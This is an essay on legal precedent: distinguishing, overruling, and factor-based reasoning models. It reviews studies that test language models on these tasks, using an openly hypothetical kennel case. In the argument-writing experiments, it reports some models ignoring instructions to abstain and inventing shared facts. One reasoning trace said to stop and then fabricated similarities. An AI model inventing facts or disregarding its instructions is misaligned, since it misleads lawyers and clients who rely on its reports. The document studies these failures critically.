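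Horty also proved that the reason model and Raz's two conditions are, in a straightforward sense, equivalent. Osei's judge can say that she is adding "unless the customer learned the terms in some other way" to the rule, or that she is ranking *told* above the customer's three factors. Either way, she has to keep the earlier ranking. This equivalence gives Raz's conditions the justification they seemed to lack, because a court that follows them avoids contradicting earlier courts' decisions about the strength of competing reasons. It also separates distinguishing, which adds a ranking to those already made, from overruling, which reverses one. The result model is a special case of the reason model in which the stated reason includes every factor that the winner had.

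### HYPO and CATO

Programmers were working with factors long before Horty. In the 1980s, the computer scientist and lawyer Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that generated arguments about American trade secret law. It represented typical fact patterns as what Ashley called dimensions. For example, a company has a stronger case if it took measures to keep its information secret, and a weaker one if it disclosed the information to outsiders.

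HYPO produced arguments in three steps, as Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP*, describe. Applied to Osei, they would look like this:

1. Osei's side cites the precedent that shares the most factors with his case, which is *Harlow*.
2. The kennel's side distinguishes *Harlow* by pointing to the phone call, and cites a counterexample. Suppose there is a case in which a kennel won after sending its terms by letter.
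3. Osei's side distinguishes the counterexample. Perhaps that customer had signed the letter and sent it back.

Two kinds of difference count in the second step. Either the precedent's winner had a factor that is missing from the new case, like Harlow's payment in Bray's case, or the new case has a factor for the precedent's loser that the precedent lacked, like the phone call. If a search finds neither, the result model's conditions are met and the precedent binds.

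A list of differences does not show which ones matter. Vincent Aleven's CATO, a program from the 1990s for teaching law students, dealt with this by arranging factors in a hierarchy, where factors are evidence for broader legal concerns and those concerns bear on the issues that decide the case. A lawyer who wants to emphasise a difference argues that it leaves one of these concerns without enough support. Her opponent tries to downplay it by finding another fact that supports the same concern.

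In Bray's case, the missing factor is payment. One reason payment might matter is that it shows the kennel accepted responsibility for the animal. If the kennel had promised in writing to keep Bray's dog in a locked run, her lawyer could downplay the difference, because the promise would also show that the kennel accepted responsibility. If nothing else in the case shows this, the kennel's lawyer can emphasise the difference.

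Zhang and colleagues state these moves as exact rules. Each link in their hierarchy is strong or weak, and a path from a factor to a concern is weak if any link in it is weak. An opposing factor with a strong path to a concern blocks weak support for that concern in the same case. A difference is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it under some concern and her opponent cannot downplay it under any.

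Osei's phone call passes this test on a plausible hierarchy where the concern is whether the customer knew the terms. *Told* strongly supports that knowledge, and nothing in *Harlow* matches it. Osei's lawyer might try to downplay the call by saying that Harlow could also have learned the terms, from the notice on the wall. But *posted* is only weak evidence of knowledge, and *unseen* blocks it because it is strong evidence against knowledge.

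This way of arguing can conflict with the reason model. If Bray's kennel made no promise, the missing payment may count as a significant difference, even though the judge must rule for Bray under the reason model. Zhang and colleagues record which factors a precedent had and who won, but not the reason the court gave. Their rules identify a good argument for the kennel, but a lawyer would still have to check whether the judge is free to accept it under *Harlow*.

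Lists of factors also leave out details. A notice in faint print and one in large red letters both count as *posted*. The stage of the case matters too. Santosh and colleagues cite Donald Berman and Carole Hafner, who pointed out in 1991 that a defendant may win on a procedural matter, such as a lack of evidence. That decision may not help a later defendant on the same facts if the new court has to decide the merits.

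For many years, people also had to read each opinion and code its factors by hand. A program that correctly compares two lists of factors may still be unable to extract those factors from the opinions.

### Where the holding ends

The kennel can win on either of two readings of *Harlow*, but the reading determines whether Osei's judge needed to distinguish it. If *Harlow* held that an unseen notice does not protect a careless kennel, Osei's case falls within the holding, and the judge had to follow or distinguish *Harlow*. But a lawyer could also state the holding as a rule about terms that the customer does not know. Osei knew the terms, so on that reading his case falls outside the holding and there is nothing to distinguish.

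Real cases have the same ambiguity. In *Balfour v Balfour* (1919), the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce a husband's promise to pay his wife £30 a month, because the couple had not meant their agreement to be legally binding. In *Merritt v Merritt* (1970), it enforced a husband's promise that involved £40 a month. The outcome differed because the Merritts had already separated when they made their agreement and had put it in writing, not because of the extra £10. *Merritt* made an exception to *Balfour* if the rule in *Balfour* covered all agreements between spouses, but fell outside that rule if it covered only spouses on good terms.

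The scope of the holding matters more when a judge would prefer to ignore the precedent. Suppose a car park relies on a sign that a driver has not seen. If *Harlow* covers every business, a trial judge must follow it or find a difference that justifies another result. If it covers only kennels, the driver can still cite it as an analogy, but the judge is free to disagree. Some theorists have suggested that the court's justification is binding, not its ruling. This would explain why a judge can distinguish a case when its justification does not fit the new facts. Lamond objects that analogies would then be binding too, because they rest on the same justifications.

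A court may need to distinguish a precedent even when the holding is stated precisely in terms of Goodhart's material facts. Lamond gives the example of a trustee who wrongly gives away trust property. The recipient acted in good faith but paid nothing, and the court orders her to return the property. In a later case, the recipient has also paid nothing, but has since used the property as security for a loan. All the material facts of the first case are present, but the second court may still decide that the loan makes a difference. Adding "and there are no other relevant facts" to the holding would account for the loan, but it would reduce the rule to a requirement not to contradict the earlier result.

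Distinguishing a precedent also changes how lawyers later state its holding. Once Osei has lost, a careful lawyer will cite *Harlow* for the rule that a notice does not protect a careless kennel if the customer has neither seen it nor heard its terms. An examiner who asks whether *Harlow* "applies" to Osei's case should therefore accept either yes or no, with a suitable explanation. A better question is whether a Westmark trial judge may rule for the kennel, and which fact would allow her to.

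## How well models distinguish precedents

Deciding whether a judge may distinguish *Harlow* in Osei's case requires comparing the factors in the two disputes and picking out the differences that matter. Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models can do this by applying the researchers' formal rules for emphasising and downplaying a difference. They used American trade secret law, the subject of the older programs HYPO and CATO. In a typical case, a company claims that a competitor or former employee wrongly took or used its confidential information.

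### Three tasks with invented cases

Software generated pairs of cases, each consisting of a precedent with a known winner and a new dispute. Each case was a list of four factors from CATO. A second program, the solver, applied the rules and computed the correct answers. The models had three tasks, with 253 pairs for each:

- **List the differences:** name every factor that could make the precedent a poor guide to the new case.
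- **Judge one difference:** decide whether a lawyer could emphasise it and whether her opponent could downplay it.
- **Find the significant differences:** name every difference that a lawyer could emphasise and her opponent could not downplay.

The prompts contained definitions, step-by-step instructions and a solved example. For the last two tasks they also contained CATO's whole hierarchy of factors, concerns and issues. A model therefore did not need to know any trade secret law.

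In an example from the paper, a company sues a former employee who knew that its information was confidential. The company had no security measures and had agreed to waive confidentiality. In the precedent, another company with no security measures lost. The employee's knowledge counts as a difference because it helps the company and was absent from the precedent. The waiver is also new, but it doesn't count because it only weakens the company's case.

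### The path that one model missed

Zhang and colleagues also print parts of two models' reasoning about a harder pair. The defendant had won the precedent, and both models correctly found four differences:

| Factor | Present in | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| **F11:** the information is about customers and suppliers | Precedent only | Defendant |
| **F27:** the company disclosed the information in a public forum | Precedent only | Defendant |
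| **F15:** the company was the only maker of the product | New case only | Company |
| **F18:** the defendant's product is identical to the company's | New case only | Company |

To distinguish the precedent, the company's lawyer could emphasise that the earlier company had disclosed its secret in public (F27). But the new company had disclosed its information to the defendant in negotiations (F1). Both facts count against a company's claim that it tried to keep its information secret, so the defendant can downplay F27. Qwen3-235B, a model from Alibaba, identified this argument correctly.

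F18 is harder because it supports two issues in the hierarchy. An identical product suggests that the defendant used the company's information, which in turn supports the conclusion that he obtained it by improper means. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b looked for facts in the precedent that would support the same two issues, found none, and called F18 significant. It had overlooked F22, the fact that the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques to get the information. The two relevant paths are:

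- **New case:** identical products → use of the information → improper means
- **Precedent:** invasive techniques → questionable means → improper means

The earlier company therefore also had evidence of improper means but still lost. The defendant can use this to downplay F18, so under the rules F18 is not significant.

A trade secret lawyer could reasonably argue in court that F18 was an important difference. Nothing in the precedent showed that the defendant had used the information, which a company normally has to prove unless it can show disclosure. Under the rules, that gap doesn't matter because the defendant has an answer on a different issue, improper means. The model still made a mistake, because it missed a path that was in the prompt.

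### A sharp drop on the last task

The table shows the share of correct answers for each task.

| Model | List the differences | Judge one difference | Find the significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
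| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 100% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

Part of the drop comes from how the last task was scored. A model had to name exactly the right set of factors, and an answer with one factor missing or one too many scored zero. Suppose a pair has four differences and a model judges each correctly 79% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will get all four right 39% of the time, which is close to Qwen's actual score of 34%.

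GPT-5's score is harder to explain. If it gets each difference right 92% of the time, it should get all four right about 72% of the time. Even if all eight factors in a pair were differences, the figure would be 52%, more than twice its actual score. The software designed separate pairs for each task, so those in the last task may have been harder. GPT-5 may also have made more mistakes because the task was longer.

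Another possibility is that the models and the solver did not always follow the same rules. The prompt tells a model to look for an alternative supporting fact in "the other case", meaning the case that lacks the factor in question. Zhang and colleagues analyse F18 this way. But in their simple example, about the employee who knew the information was confidential, they look for the alternative in the same case as the factor. Both methods give the same answer in that example. If the solver looked in the same case for some other pairs, it would have marked correct answers as wrong.

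The scores for judging one difference are also a little unclear. According to the paper, a model had to answer two yes/no questions correctly, one about emphasising and one about downplaying, but the printed prompt contains only one question, whether the difference is significant. Guessing on a single yes/no question would score about 50%, so Qwen's 30% without reasoning would be worse than guessing.

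These results measure careful rule-following more than legal judgment. The study has no score for lawyers, who might also do badly if they had to trace every path through a large diagram and got no credit for a nearly correct list. All six models date from 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so the low scores on the last task don't show what current models can do.

A lawyer doesn't need a language model to compare factors, since the solver does that without mistakes once it has them. It would make more sense to have a model read the opinions and extract the factors, then let ordinary software compare them. Ashley (2026), in *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation*, describes hybrid systems that combine language models with parts of the older programs. He also thinks models can identify how strongly a factor is present, which could help distinguish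 a notice in faint print from one in large red letters.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment does not test whether a model can extract factors. A test of that could describe both *Harlow* and Osei's dispute in ordinary prose, once with the phone call and once without it. The model would have to identify the call as relevant and ignore the fact that Osei's animal is a cat.

### Longer reasoning before wrong answers

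*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* reports that when GPT-5 judged one difference, it used 45% more reasoning tokens before a wrong answer than before a right one, an average of 4,456 compared with 3,081. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models get stuck in unproductive loops and fail to detect errors in their reasoning.

The link between wrong answers and higher token use is less consistent than the study implies. The study compares right and wrong answers on two tasks for each of five models that reasoned before answering. Wrong answers took more tokens in eight of the ten comparisons, though for Gemini 2.5 Flash on one task the gap was only about 0.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers in both tasks.

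A simpler explanation is that hard questions take longer and produce more mistakes. A model that reasoned at length and got a question wrong would not necessarily have done better with less reasoning. The scores in the table suggest that reasoning helped a great deal, since Qwen scored 34% on the last task with reasoning and 0% without it. The reasoning version of Qwen also used more tokens than any other model and had the best score on that task. But Gemini 2.5 Flash used nearly as many and had the worst score of the five. To find out whether extra reasoning helps or hurts, researchers would have to give one model the same pairs several times, with different limits on how long it can reason.

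### Writing both sides of the argument

Lawyers usually distinguish a precedent because an opponent has cited it. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues asked eight models to write both sides of such an exchange, following HYPO's three steps and using one precedent for each side. Human reviewers in an earlier pilot study had found that models could get this structure right but were less reliable about the facts.

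The new study used 90 invented sets of cases, each with a current case and two precedents. Each case was a list of about 12 factors. In 30 sets, the current case shared factors with both precedents. Another 30 sets had the precedents in reverse order, so a model had to work out which side each one helped. In the last 30, the current case shared no factors with either precedent. The prompt instructed models to give a fixed reply and stop if they found no common factors.

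GPT-4.1 listed the factors attributed to each case in each argument, so that software could check them against the originals. The first two columns of results below are for the standard sets, and the third is for the sets with nothing in common. Factor accuracy is 100% minus the number of misattributed factors as a percentage of all the factors in the set.

| Model | Factor accuracy | Share of factors used | Stopped when nothing was shared |
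|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 85.2% | 86.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 96.5% | 69.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.4% | 77.5% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.4% | 64.6% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 91.7% | 61.4% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 91.4% | 72.6% | 23.3% |

A set contains about 36 factors, so an accuracy of 97% means roughly one misattributed factor in every argument, and 91% means about three. These mistakes matter a lot when distinguishing a case, because the whole argument is about which facts are in one case and missing from the other. GPT-4o, for example, wrongly wrote that a precedent included the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential, and so claimed a similarity that did not exist.

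Models left facts out more often than they misplaced them. Llama 3 8B omitted one of the company's best points, that a former employee had brought product information to the defendant in both the current case and the company's precedent. But a good argument doesn't need every factor, so a perfect score on the share of factors used isn't a sensible target.

Three models never stopped when the cases had nothing in common, although the prompt told them to. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that it should check for common factors and stop if there were none. It then argued that the current case and the precedent shared two factors.

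The DeepSeek example and the scores contradict the paper's error analysis, which describes the arguments in these sets as free of misattributed facts. Llama 3 8B wrote an argument for each of these sets, and its factor accuracy on them was 85%, or about five misattributed factors per set.

### Adding a reviewer

GPT-4o abstained in 26 of the 30 sets where it should have. *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion* (Zhang and Ashley, 2025) reports a similar experiment in which it never abstained in 90 sets of cases with nothing in common, even when the prompt stressed the need to abstain. The cases in that experiment were shorter, with four to six factors each, and the instructions were different. How often a model abstains in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to what it will do with another prompt.

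GPT-4o also misattributed more factors when the cases had none in common, which left no honest argument to make. It misattributed nearly two factors per argument then, compared with about one in every nine arguments when the cases shared factors.

Zhang and Ashley then added two reviewers, the same model with different instructions. One checked the argument's facts against the cases and could order the system to stop. The other improved the writing. The table shows how often the system correctly stopped. In the sets with the wrong winner, the defendant had won the precedent meant to support the company, and the company had won the one meant to support the defendant.

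| Model | Alone, wrong winner | With reviewers, wrong winner | Alone, nothing shared | With reviewers, nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 73.3% | 0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 92.2% | 0% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 87.8% | 5.6% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1% | 92.2% | 0% | 42.2% |

The reviewers made a large difference, but three of the four systems still argued from unrelated cases more often than not. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from having a separate reviewer, because the reviewer's instructions named the two situations in which it had to stop, and a single model with equally specific instructions might have done better too. The reviewers probably didn't stop many legitimate arguments, because on the ordinary sets the reviewed arguments used 89% to 97% of the available factors.

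One mistake that a reviewer caught shows how a model can treat a difference between cases as a similarity. The company's precedent included two facts that the current case lacked: disclosures to outsiders were under confidentiality restrictions, and the defendant had used restricted materials. The current defendant should have used both differences to distinguish the precedent. Llama 4 Maverick, working without reviewers, wrote that the current case had both facts too and counted them in the company's favour.

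In these sets, a good lawyer would sometimes argue from the precedent instead of stopping. Suppose a company won the earlier case because the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the company in a new case has no such agreement but does have security measures. The cases share no factor, but both companies took steps to protect their information, and CATO's hierarchy was designed to capture this kind of connection. A precedent can also be useful when the shared factor favors the other side. In one of Zhang and Ashley's examples, a company won even though its confidentiality agreement was vague. A later company with the same weakness could cite that case to show that a vague agreement does not necessarily defeat its claim.

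The models that kept writing disobeyed their instructions, but what they attempted was not always impossible. Inventing a shared fact, however, is always an error.

### Distinguished and criticised cases in real opinions

In all these experiments, the models received cases as ready-made lists of factors. Verma used real court opinions in a small test that involved distinguishing, but the model had to judge whether a citation supported a claim.

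To make each bad citation, Verma's program took a paragraph that correctly cited a case and replaced that case with another decision that the case had distinguished or criticised. Suppose a brief correctly cites *Harlow* for the rule about unseen notices, and *Harlow* had distinguished an older decision in which a riding stable won because the customer had read its notice. The program would replace *Harlow* with the stable case. Both cases are about notices and careless businesses, but they had different outcomes.

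Verma tested 33 to 35 bad citations to distinguished cases and 34 to 37 to criticised ones, depending on the model and prompt. The test also included 24 to 27 good citations involving cases with a distinguishing relationship and 17 or 18 involving cases with a critical one. The table gives results for five of the fourteen configurations with the original prompt, next to their recall on wrong pages in opinions.

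| Model | Distinguished case caught | Criticised case caught | Wrong page caught | Good citations flagged (distinguishing) | Good citations flagged (criticism) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 94.6% | 60.6% | 74.1% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.2% | 73.0% | 55.5% | 14.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 97.1% | 81.1% | 59.8% | 11.1% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 67.6% | 36.5% | 3.7% | 0% |
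| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2% | 81.1% | 56.3% | 0% | 0% |

In most comparisons, the models detected these substitutions more often than wrong pages, although Verma remarks that the substitutions may be even harder to detect. All fourteen configurations caught a larger share of the distinguished and criticised cases than of the wrong pages in opinions. All fourteen also caught a larger share of the distinguished cases than of the wrong pages in briefs, but five caught a smaller share of the criticised cases.

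These substitutions compare more naturally with Verma's other swaps between cases, because both change the cited authority itself. Nine of the fourteen configurations caught a smaller share of criticised cases than of ordinary swaps within the same document. Criticised cases may be somewhat harder, but the sets are too small to be sure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 81.1%, for example, is 30 out of 37, so its true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

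GPT-4o caught every distinguished case, but it also flagged 20 of the 27 good citations in the matching set, so its perfect recall means little. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better overall, with no false alarms in either set. The stricter prompt raised recall for most models. It also caused more false alarms for some, but GPT-5.4 without reasoning went from flagging 14.8% of the good citations in the distinguishing set to none.

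A model could do well on this test without being able to distinguish a case. It only has to recognize that the substituted decision doesn't support the paragraph. It doesn't have to explain why the earlier court set that decision aside, or judge whether a new dispute differs enough to justify a different result.

Some of the citations counted as bad may also be acceptable. Courts often distinguish a case while agreeing with its rule, because the rule leads to a different result on different facts. The stable's customer lost because she had read the notice, but the court might well have written that a notice binds only customers who know its terms. That sentence would support the brief's claim about unseen notices, at least as dictum, so a model would have a good reason to accept the citation.

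## Whether a precedent is still good law

A lawyer can state the holding of *Harlow* correctly, cite the right page and face no argument that the case is distinguishable, and still rely on a rule that no court has to follow. Suppose that in 2024 Westmark's supreme court overrules *Harlow* in *Dunn v. Lakeside Kennels*, holding that a notice in plain view binds any customer who could have read it. *Harlow* is then no longer what lawyers call "good law", but readers can't tell that from the *Harlow* opinion itself and have to find out about *Dunn*.

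A language model may have learned about *Dunn* in training, or it may be given the opinion itself or a record that lists *Dunn* as the overruling case. Researchers have tested each situation, although the test with a record used technical standards instead of court decisions.

### How later decisions affect a precedent

A precedent can lose force without a court overruling it. A higher court may reverse the decision on appeal. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites a reversal rate of about 7.8% for lower-court decisions. A legislature may replace the rule with a statute. A later court may also narrow the decision but leave it standing. In *Solem v. Helm* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down a life sentence as out of proportion to the crime. *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991) narrowed that decision, and *𝛿-Stance* (Gupta, Rice and O'Connor, 2025) describes *Solem* as being in "legal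 limbo".

Criticism alone changes less. If a judge in a neighbouring state writes that *Harlow* was badly reasoned, Westmark's trial judges must still follow it.

Lawyers check a case's status with a citator, a service that lists the later decisions citing the case and records how each one treated it. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) describes the leading US services: Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. Legal editors choose a label for each later decision, such as "overruled", "criticized by" or "distinguished by", and coloured flags warn readers of negative treatment.

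The lawyer still has to read the later decisions, because a flag applies to a whole case and she is citing it for one proposition. If *Harlow* had also settled how to value an injured dog, *Dunn* might have left that holding intact. The editors also make mistakes. Paul Hellyer compared the three services in 2018, and Demir and Canbaz report that such comparisons found many missed or mislabelled negative treatments.

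Checking whether a precedent is still good law is harder without a citator. The developers of the public defenders' search tool had it search old briefs and internal documents instead of searching case law directly, which might return opinions that were no longer good law. Some of those briefs and documents contain alerts about overturned cases.

### Naming the overruled case

In *LegalBench* (2023), one task gives a model an excerpt from an opinion and asks whether it overrules an earlier decision. A phrase like "we overrule" can give the answer away. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, used full opinions from the US Supreme Court, with a median length of 17,607 words. They had 236 pairs, each made up of an overruling decision and the case or cases it overruled, and gave five models three tasks:

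- **Name the case:** list every case that the opinion overruled.
- **Confirm an overruling:** answer true, false or unknown when asked whether the later case overruled the earlier one. The right answer was always "true".
- **Reject a reversed overruling:** answer the same question with the two cases swapped. An earlier case cannot overrule a later one, so the right answer was always "false".

| Model | Name the case | Confirm an overruling | Reject a reversed overruling |
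|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |

The first task was marked strictly. *Payne v. Tennessee*, the 1991 decision on evidence about a murder's effect on the victim's family, overruled two earlier cases, and an answer that named only one of them got no credit. Other answers were plainly wrong. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite said that a 1914 decision had overruled a case from 1925.

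GPT-5 answered "false" to 55 of the 236 true overrulings, so a lawyer who trusted it would have treated 55 overruled cases as good law. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times. But it had correctly named the overruled case in 173 opinions, so it often failed to confirm overrulings it could apparently identify on its own. Qwen's score of 2.1% is also odd, since it could list every difference between two trade secret cases. The instructions or the software may explain some of these low scores.

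Zhang and colleagues argue that models' high scores on reversed overrulings and low scores on true ones show shallow reasoning. But neither yes/no task required deeper reasoning, since a program could get every answer right just by checking which case came later. A better test would include earlier cases that the opinion discusses but does not overrule. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) used a similar control when testing models' memory, asking what year a case was overruled when no court had overruled it.

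GPT-5 named the overruled case in 82.5% of the pairs from 1954 onwards, 53.8% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35.3% of those from before 1882. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the older opinions' unfamiliar language. Memorization could also explain it, since famous modern overrulings appear in many later texts. Running the test without the text of the opinions would help to separate the two explanations. The oldest group has only 17 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores varied much less across the three periods, from 64.7% to 74.7%.

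### Some mistakes cost more than others

Most negative treatment is milder than overruling. Demir and Canbaz took 239 citations that a commercial citator had flagged as negative and Hellyer had labelled, and asked four models to classify the treatment. They accepted any label an expert could reasonably choose. They also grouped the labels and gave each group a severity score. The last column shows how many citations in each group the best model found.

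| Treatment | Severity | Citations | Found by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidated, for example overruled or reversed | 5 | 30 | 70% |
| Criticised or questioned | 4 | 49 | 55% |
| Limited or distinguished | 3 | 156 | 80% |
| Conflict between courts noted | 2 | 16 | 75% |
| Neutral (the citator was wrong) | 1 | 10 | 50% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash chose an acceptable group for 79.1% of the citations. Always answering "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%. With the full list of detailed labels, GPT-5-mini did best at 67.7%, and always answering "distinguished" would have scored 55%.

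Gemini missed nine of the 30 invalidated cases, which lawyers most need to know about. Each miss lowers accuracy no more than confusing "criticised" with "questioned" does, so Demir and Canbaz also averaged the gap in severity between the right answer and the model's answer. Calling an overruled case neutral is an error of 4, while calling it criticised is an error of 1. This measure changed the ranking on the detailed labels. GPT-5-mini chose the right label more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (67.7% against 64.6%), but its average error was larger (0.43 against 0.38).

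The idea is sound, but the scale is debatable. It gives a false alarm about a good case the same weight as a missed overruling when the two errors are the same size. A false alarm usually just means extra reading for the lawyer, whereas she may lose the case if an overruling is missed. The scale also ranks "distinguished" as more severe than a noted conflict, even though a distinguished case may keep all its force in the court that decided it.

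The model made some errors by confusing a precedent with someone's account of it. In one opinion, the court corrected a party who had read *Kail v. Heckler* too broadly. The model concluded that the court had narrowed *Kail*, when the court had only rejected the party's reading.

Demir and Canbaz say in one place that the models were given the paragraphs discussing the cited case, and in another that they were given the full text of the opinion. If the models saw only those paragraphs, they did not have to find the treatment, which is a large part of an editor's job.

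### When the record has a gap

Giving a model a citator's record could help, but these records are incomplete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested how well a model checks an answer against a record that lacks the relevant entry. They used internet technical standards, which are often replaced by newer ones. The model saw the titles, dates and summaries of both the old document and its replacement, and had to notice that the answer cited the old one.

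Four models caught nearly every outdated citation when the record was correct. Shah and colleagues then deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from the record, so it listed the 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each model caught.

| Model | Caught with no record | Caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
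| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. Warning the models that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches for the three larger models but also brought back false alarms.

A model checking a brief might likewise accept *Harlow* because its citator entry has no flag, even if the model is also given *Dunn*. Without a record, though, a model might do worse on court decisions than these models did on standards. Two-thirds of the replaced standards had nearly the same title as their successors, which made the replacement easy to spot, but *Dunn* has a different name and different facts from *Harlow*.

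### Everyday claims about the Supreme Court

People without legal training tend to ask about a rule, not a named case. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) contains 6,294 plain-language claims based on summaries of 3,299 US Supreme Court cases. A claim is "supported" if it follows from a valid holding, "refuted" if it contradicts one, and "overruled" if it relies on a holding that the Court later overturned. One language model wrote the claims, another checked them, and people then reviewed the 500 claims in the test set.

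GPT-4o labelled 60.0% of the test claims correctly from memory and 57.4% with open web search. The difference of 13 claims could easily be chance. Neither score is much better than the 56% a program would get by labelling every claim "supported".

Search also slightly lowered GPT-4o's score for naming the right cases, partly because it turned up cases outside the permitted list. But Putta and colleagues trained a small search model on their data and had it search only the 3,299 cases. On average, it put 79% of the right cases in its top five results, up from 54% before training.

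The results provide little evidence about overruling. Only 43 of the test claims are labelled "overruled", and Putta and colleagues give no separate score for them. The labels also overlap, because a claim based on a holding the Court has overturned contradicts the newer case and so also fits the definition of "refuted".

To find overruled claims, Putta and colleagues had a model look for contradictions between cases, then checked whether the later decision had an outcome such as "reversed" or "remanded" (sent back to a lower court). But that outcome applies to the lower court's judgment, not to the precedent. In *Payne*, for example, the Court overruled two precedents while affirming the lower court's judgment. Human reviewers accepted only 44 of the 59 "overruled" claims they reviewed, compared with about 90% of the other claims they reviewed, and nobody reviewed the 457 "overruled" claims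 in the training set.

### How strongly a case supports a claim

Even a case that is still good law may support a claim only weakly. Judges use signals such as *see* and *but see* to show how strongly a case supports or contradicts a claim, and Gupta and colleagues turned these signals into a scale. A citation with no signal scores +3, *see* scores +2, *cf.* +1, *but see* −2 and *contra* −3. *See generally*, which introduces background reading, scores 0.

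One dataset has about 2.3 million examples from US opinions. Each contains the text before a citation, the judge's parenthetical about the cited case, and the citation signal, such as *see* or *but see*, which the model has to predict. In one example, a Connecticut court wrote that a defendant must sometimes prove that the government harmed his defence by intruding on talks with his lawyer. The court cited one case with *see* because the defendants there had failed to prove harm, and another with *but see* because the court there had not required proof of harm.

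GPT-4o was fairly good at telling support from opposition, with F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.77. Its scores fell to between 0.35 and 0.39 when it also had to separate direct from indirect support or opposition. Two early reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as well as GPT-4o. On a version with only four signals, GPT-4o scored 0.49, while a far smaller model trained on the dataset scored 0.55.

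Some of this difficulty may come from the citation signals, because their official definitions have changed over the years and judges don't always follow them. When a new edition of the citation manual redefined *see* in the 1990s, the trained model's accuracy on opinions from that period stayed about the same, which suggests that judges kept using the old meaning. Without a human score for comparison, we can't tell how much better a model could do.

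A signal also doesn't show whether a case is binding. After *Dunn*, a lawyer could still cite *Harlow*, without a signal, for the rule about unseen notices, but she would have to add that *Dunn* overruled *Harlow*.

### Five conditions for a legal claim

In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose checking all of this together for every claim that could affect what the user does. A claim has warrant if the authority behind it exists, applies in the relevant jurisdiction, is current on the relevant date, has the status the answer gives it, and supports the claim.

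Suppose a model tells a Westmark kennel owner in 2025 that an unseen notice cannot protect her, and cites *Harlow* as binding. The case exists and supports the claim, but it is neither current nor binding. The same answer would have met all five conditions in 2020.

Existing tests cover the conditions unevenly:

| Condition | Tests that measure it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | Chen and colleagues' citation test; the Princeton citation checker | Cases missing from free databases |
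| Applies in the jurisdiction | No direct test among these studies | Whether a model notices that a case comes from the wrong court |
| Is current | Zhang and colleagues; Demir and Canbaz; Putta and colleagues | Whether the particular holding survives; changes made by statute |
| Has the claimed status | PARCEL's swaps of majority and dissent | Dicta presented as holdings; persuasive cases presented as binding |
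| Supports the proposition | Verma; PARCEL; the Princeton citation checker | Subtle overstatements by real lawyers |

Newer tests combine several conditions, but not all five. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores citations in Chinese legal research reports on whether the source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully and whether it supports the claim. It does not separately score whether the source is current or binding. When one model had tools to search statutes and cases, its score for supplying evidence rose from 0.32 to 0.49, but its citation reliability fell from 0.77 to 0.74.

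The date matters because an older version of the law may apply to a case. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a 2014 Thai case in which a sister could not claim a dead woman's social security payment because the statute did not list siblings. The current version does list them, so a model that relies on it gets the old case wrong. Across 13 models, using the current text instead of the old one lowered scores by 0.45 points out of ten when the rule itself had changed, but did not lower them when only the wording had changed. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also checked 53 legal benchmarks and found none that graded models on which version of the law they used.

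### Objections to the warrant proposal

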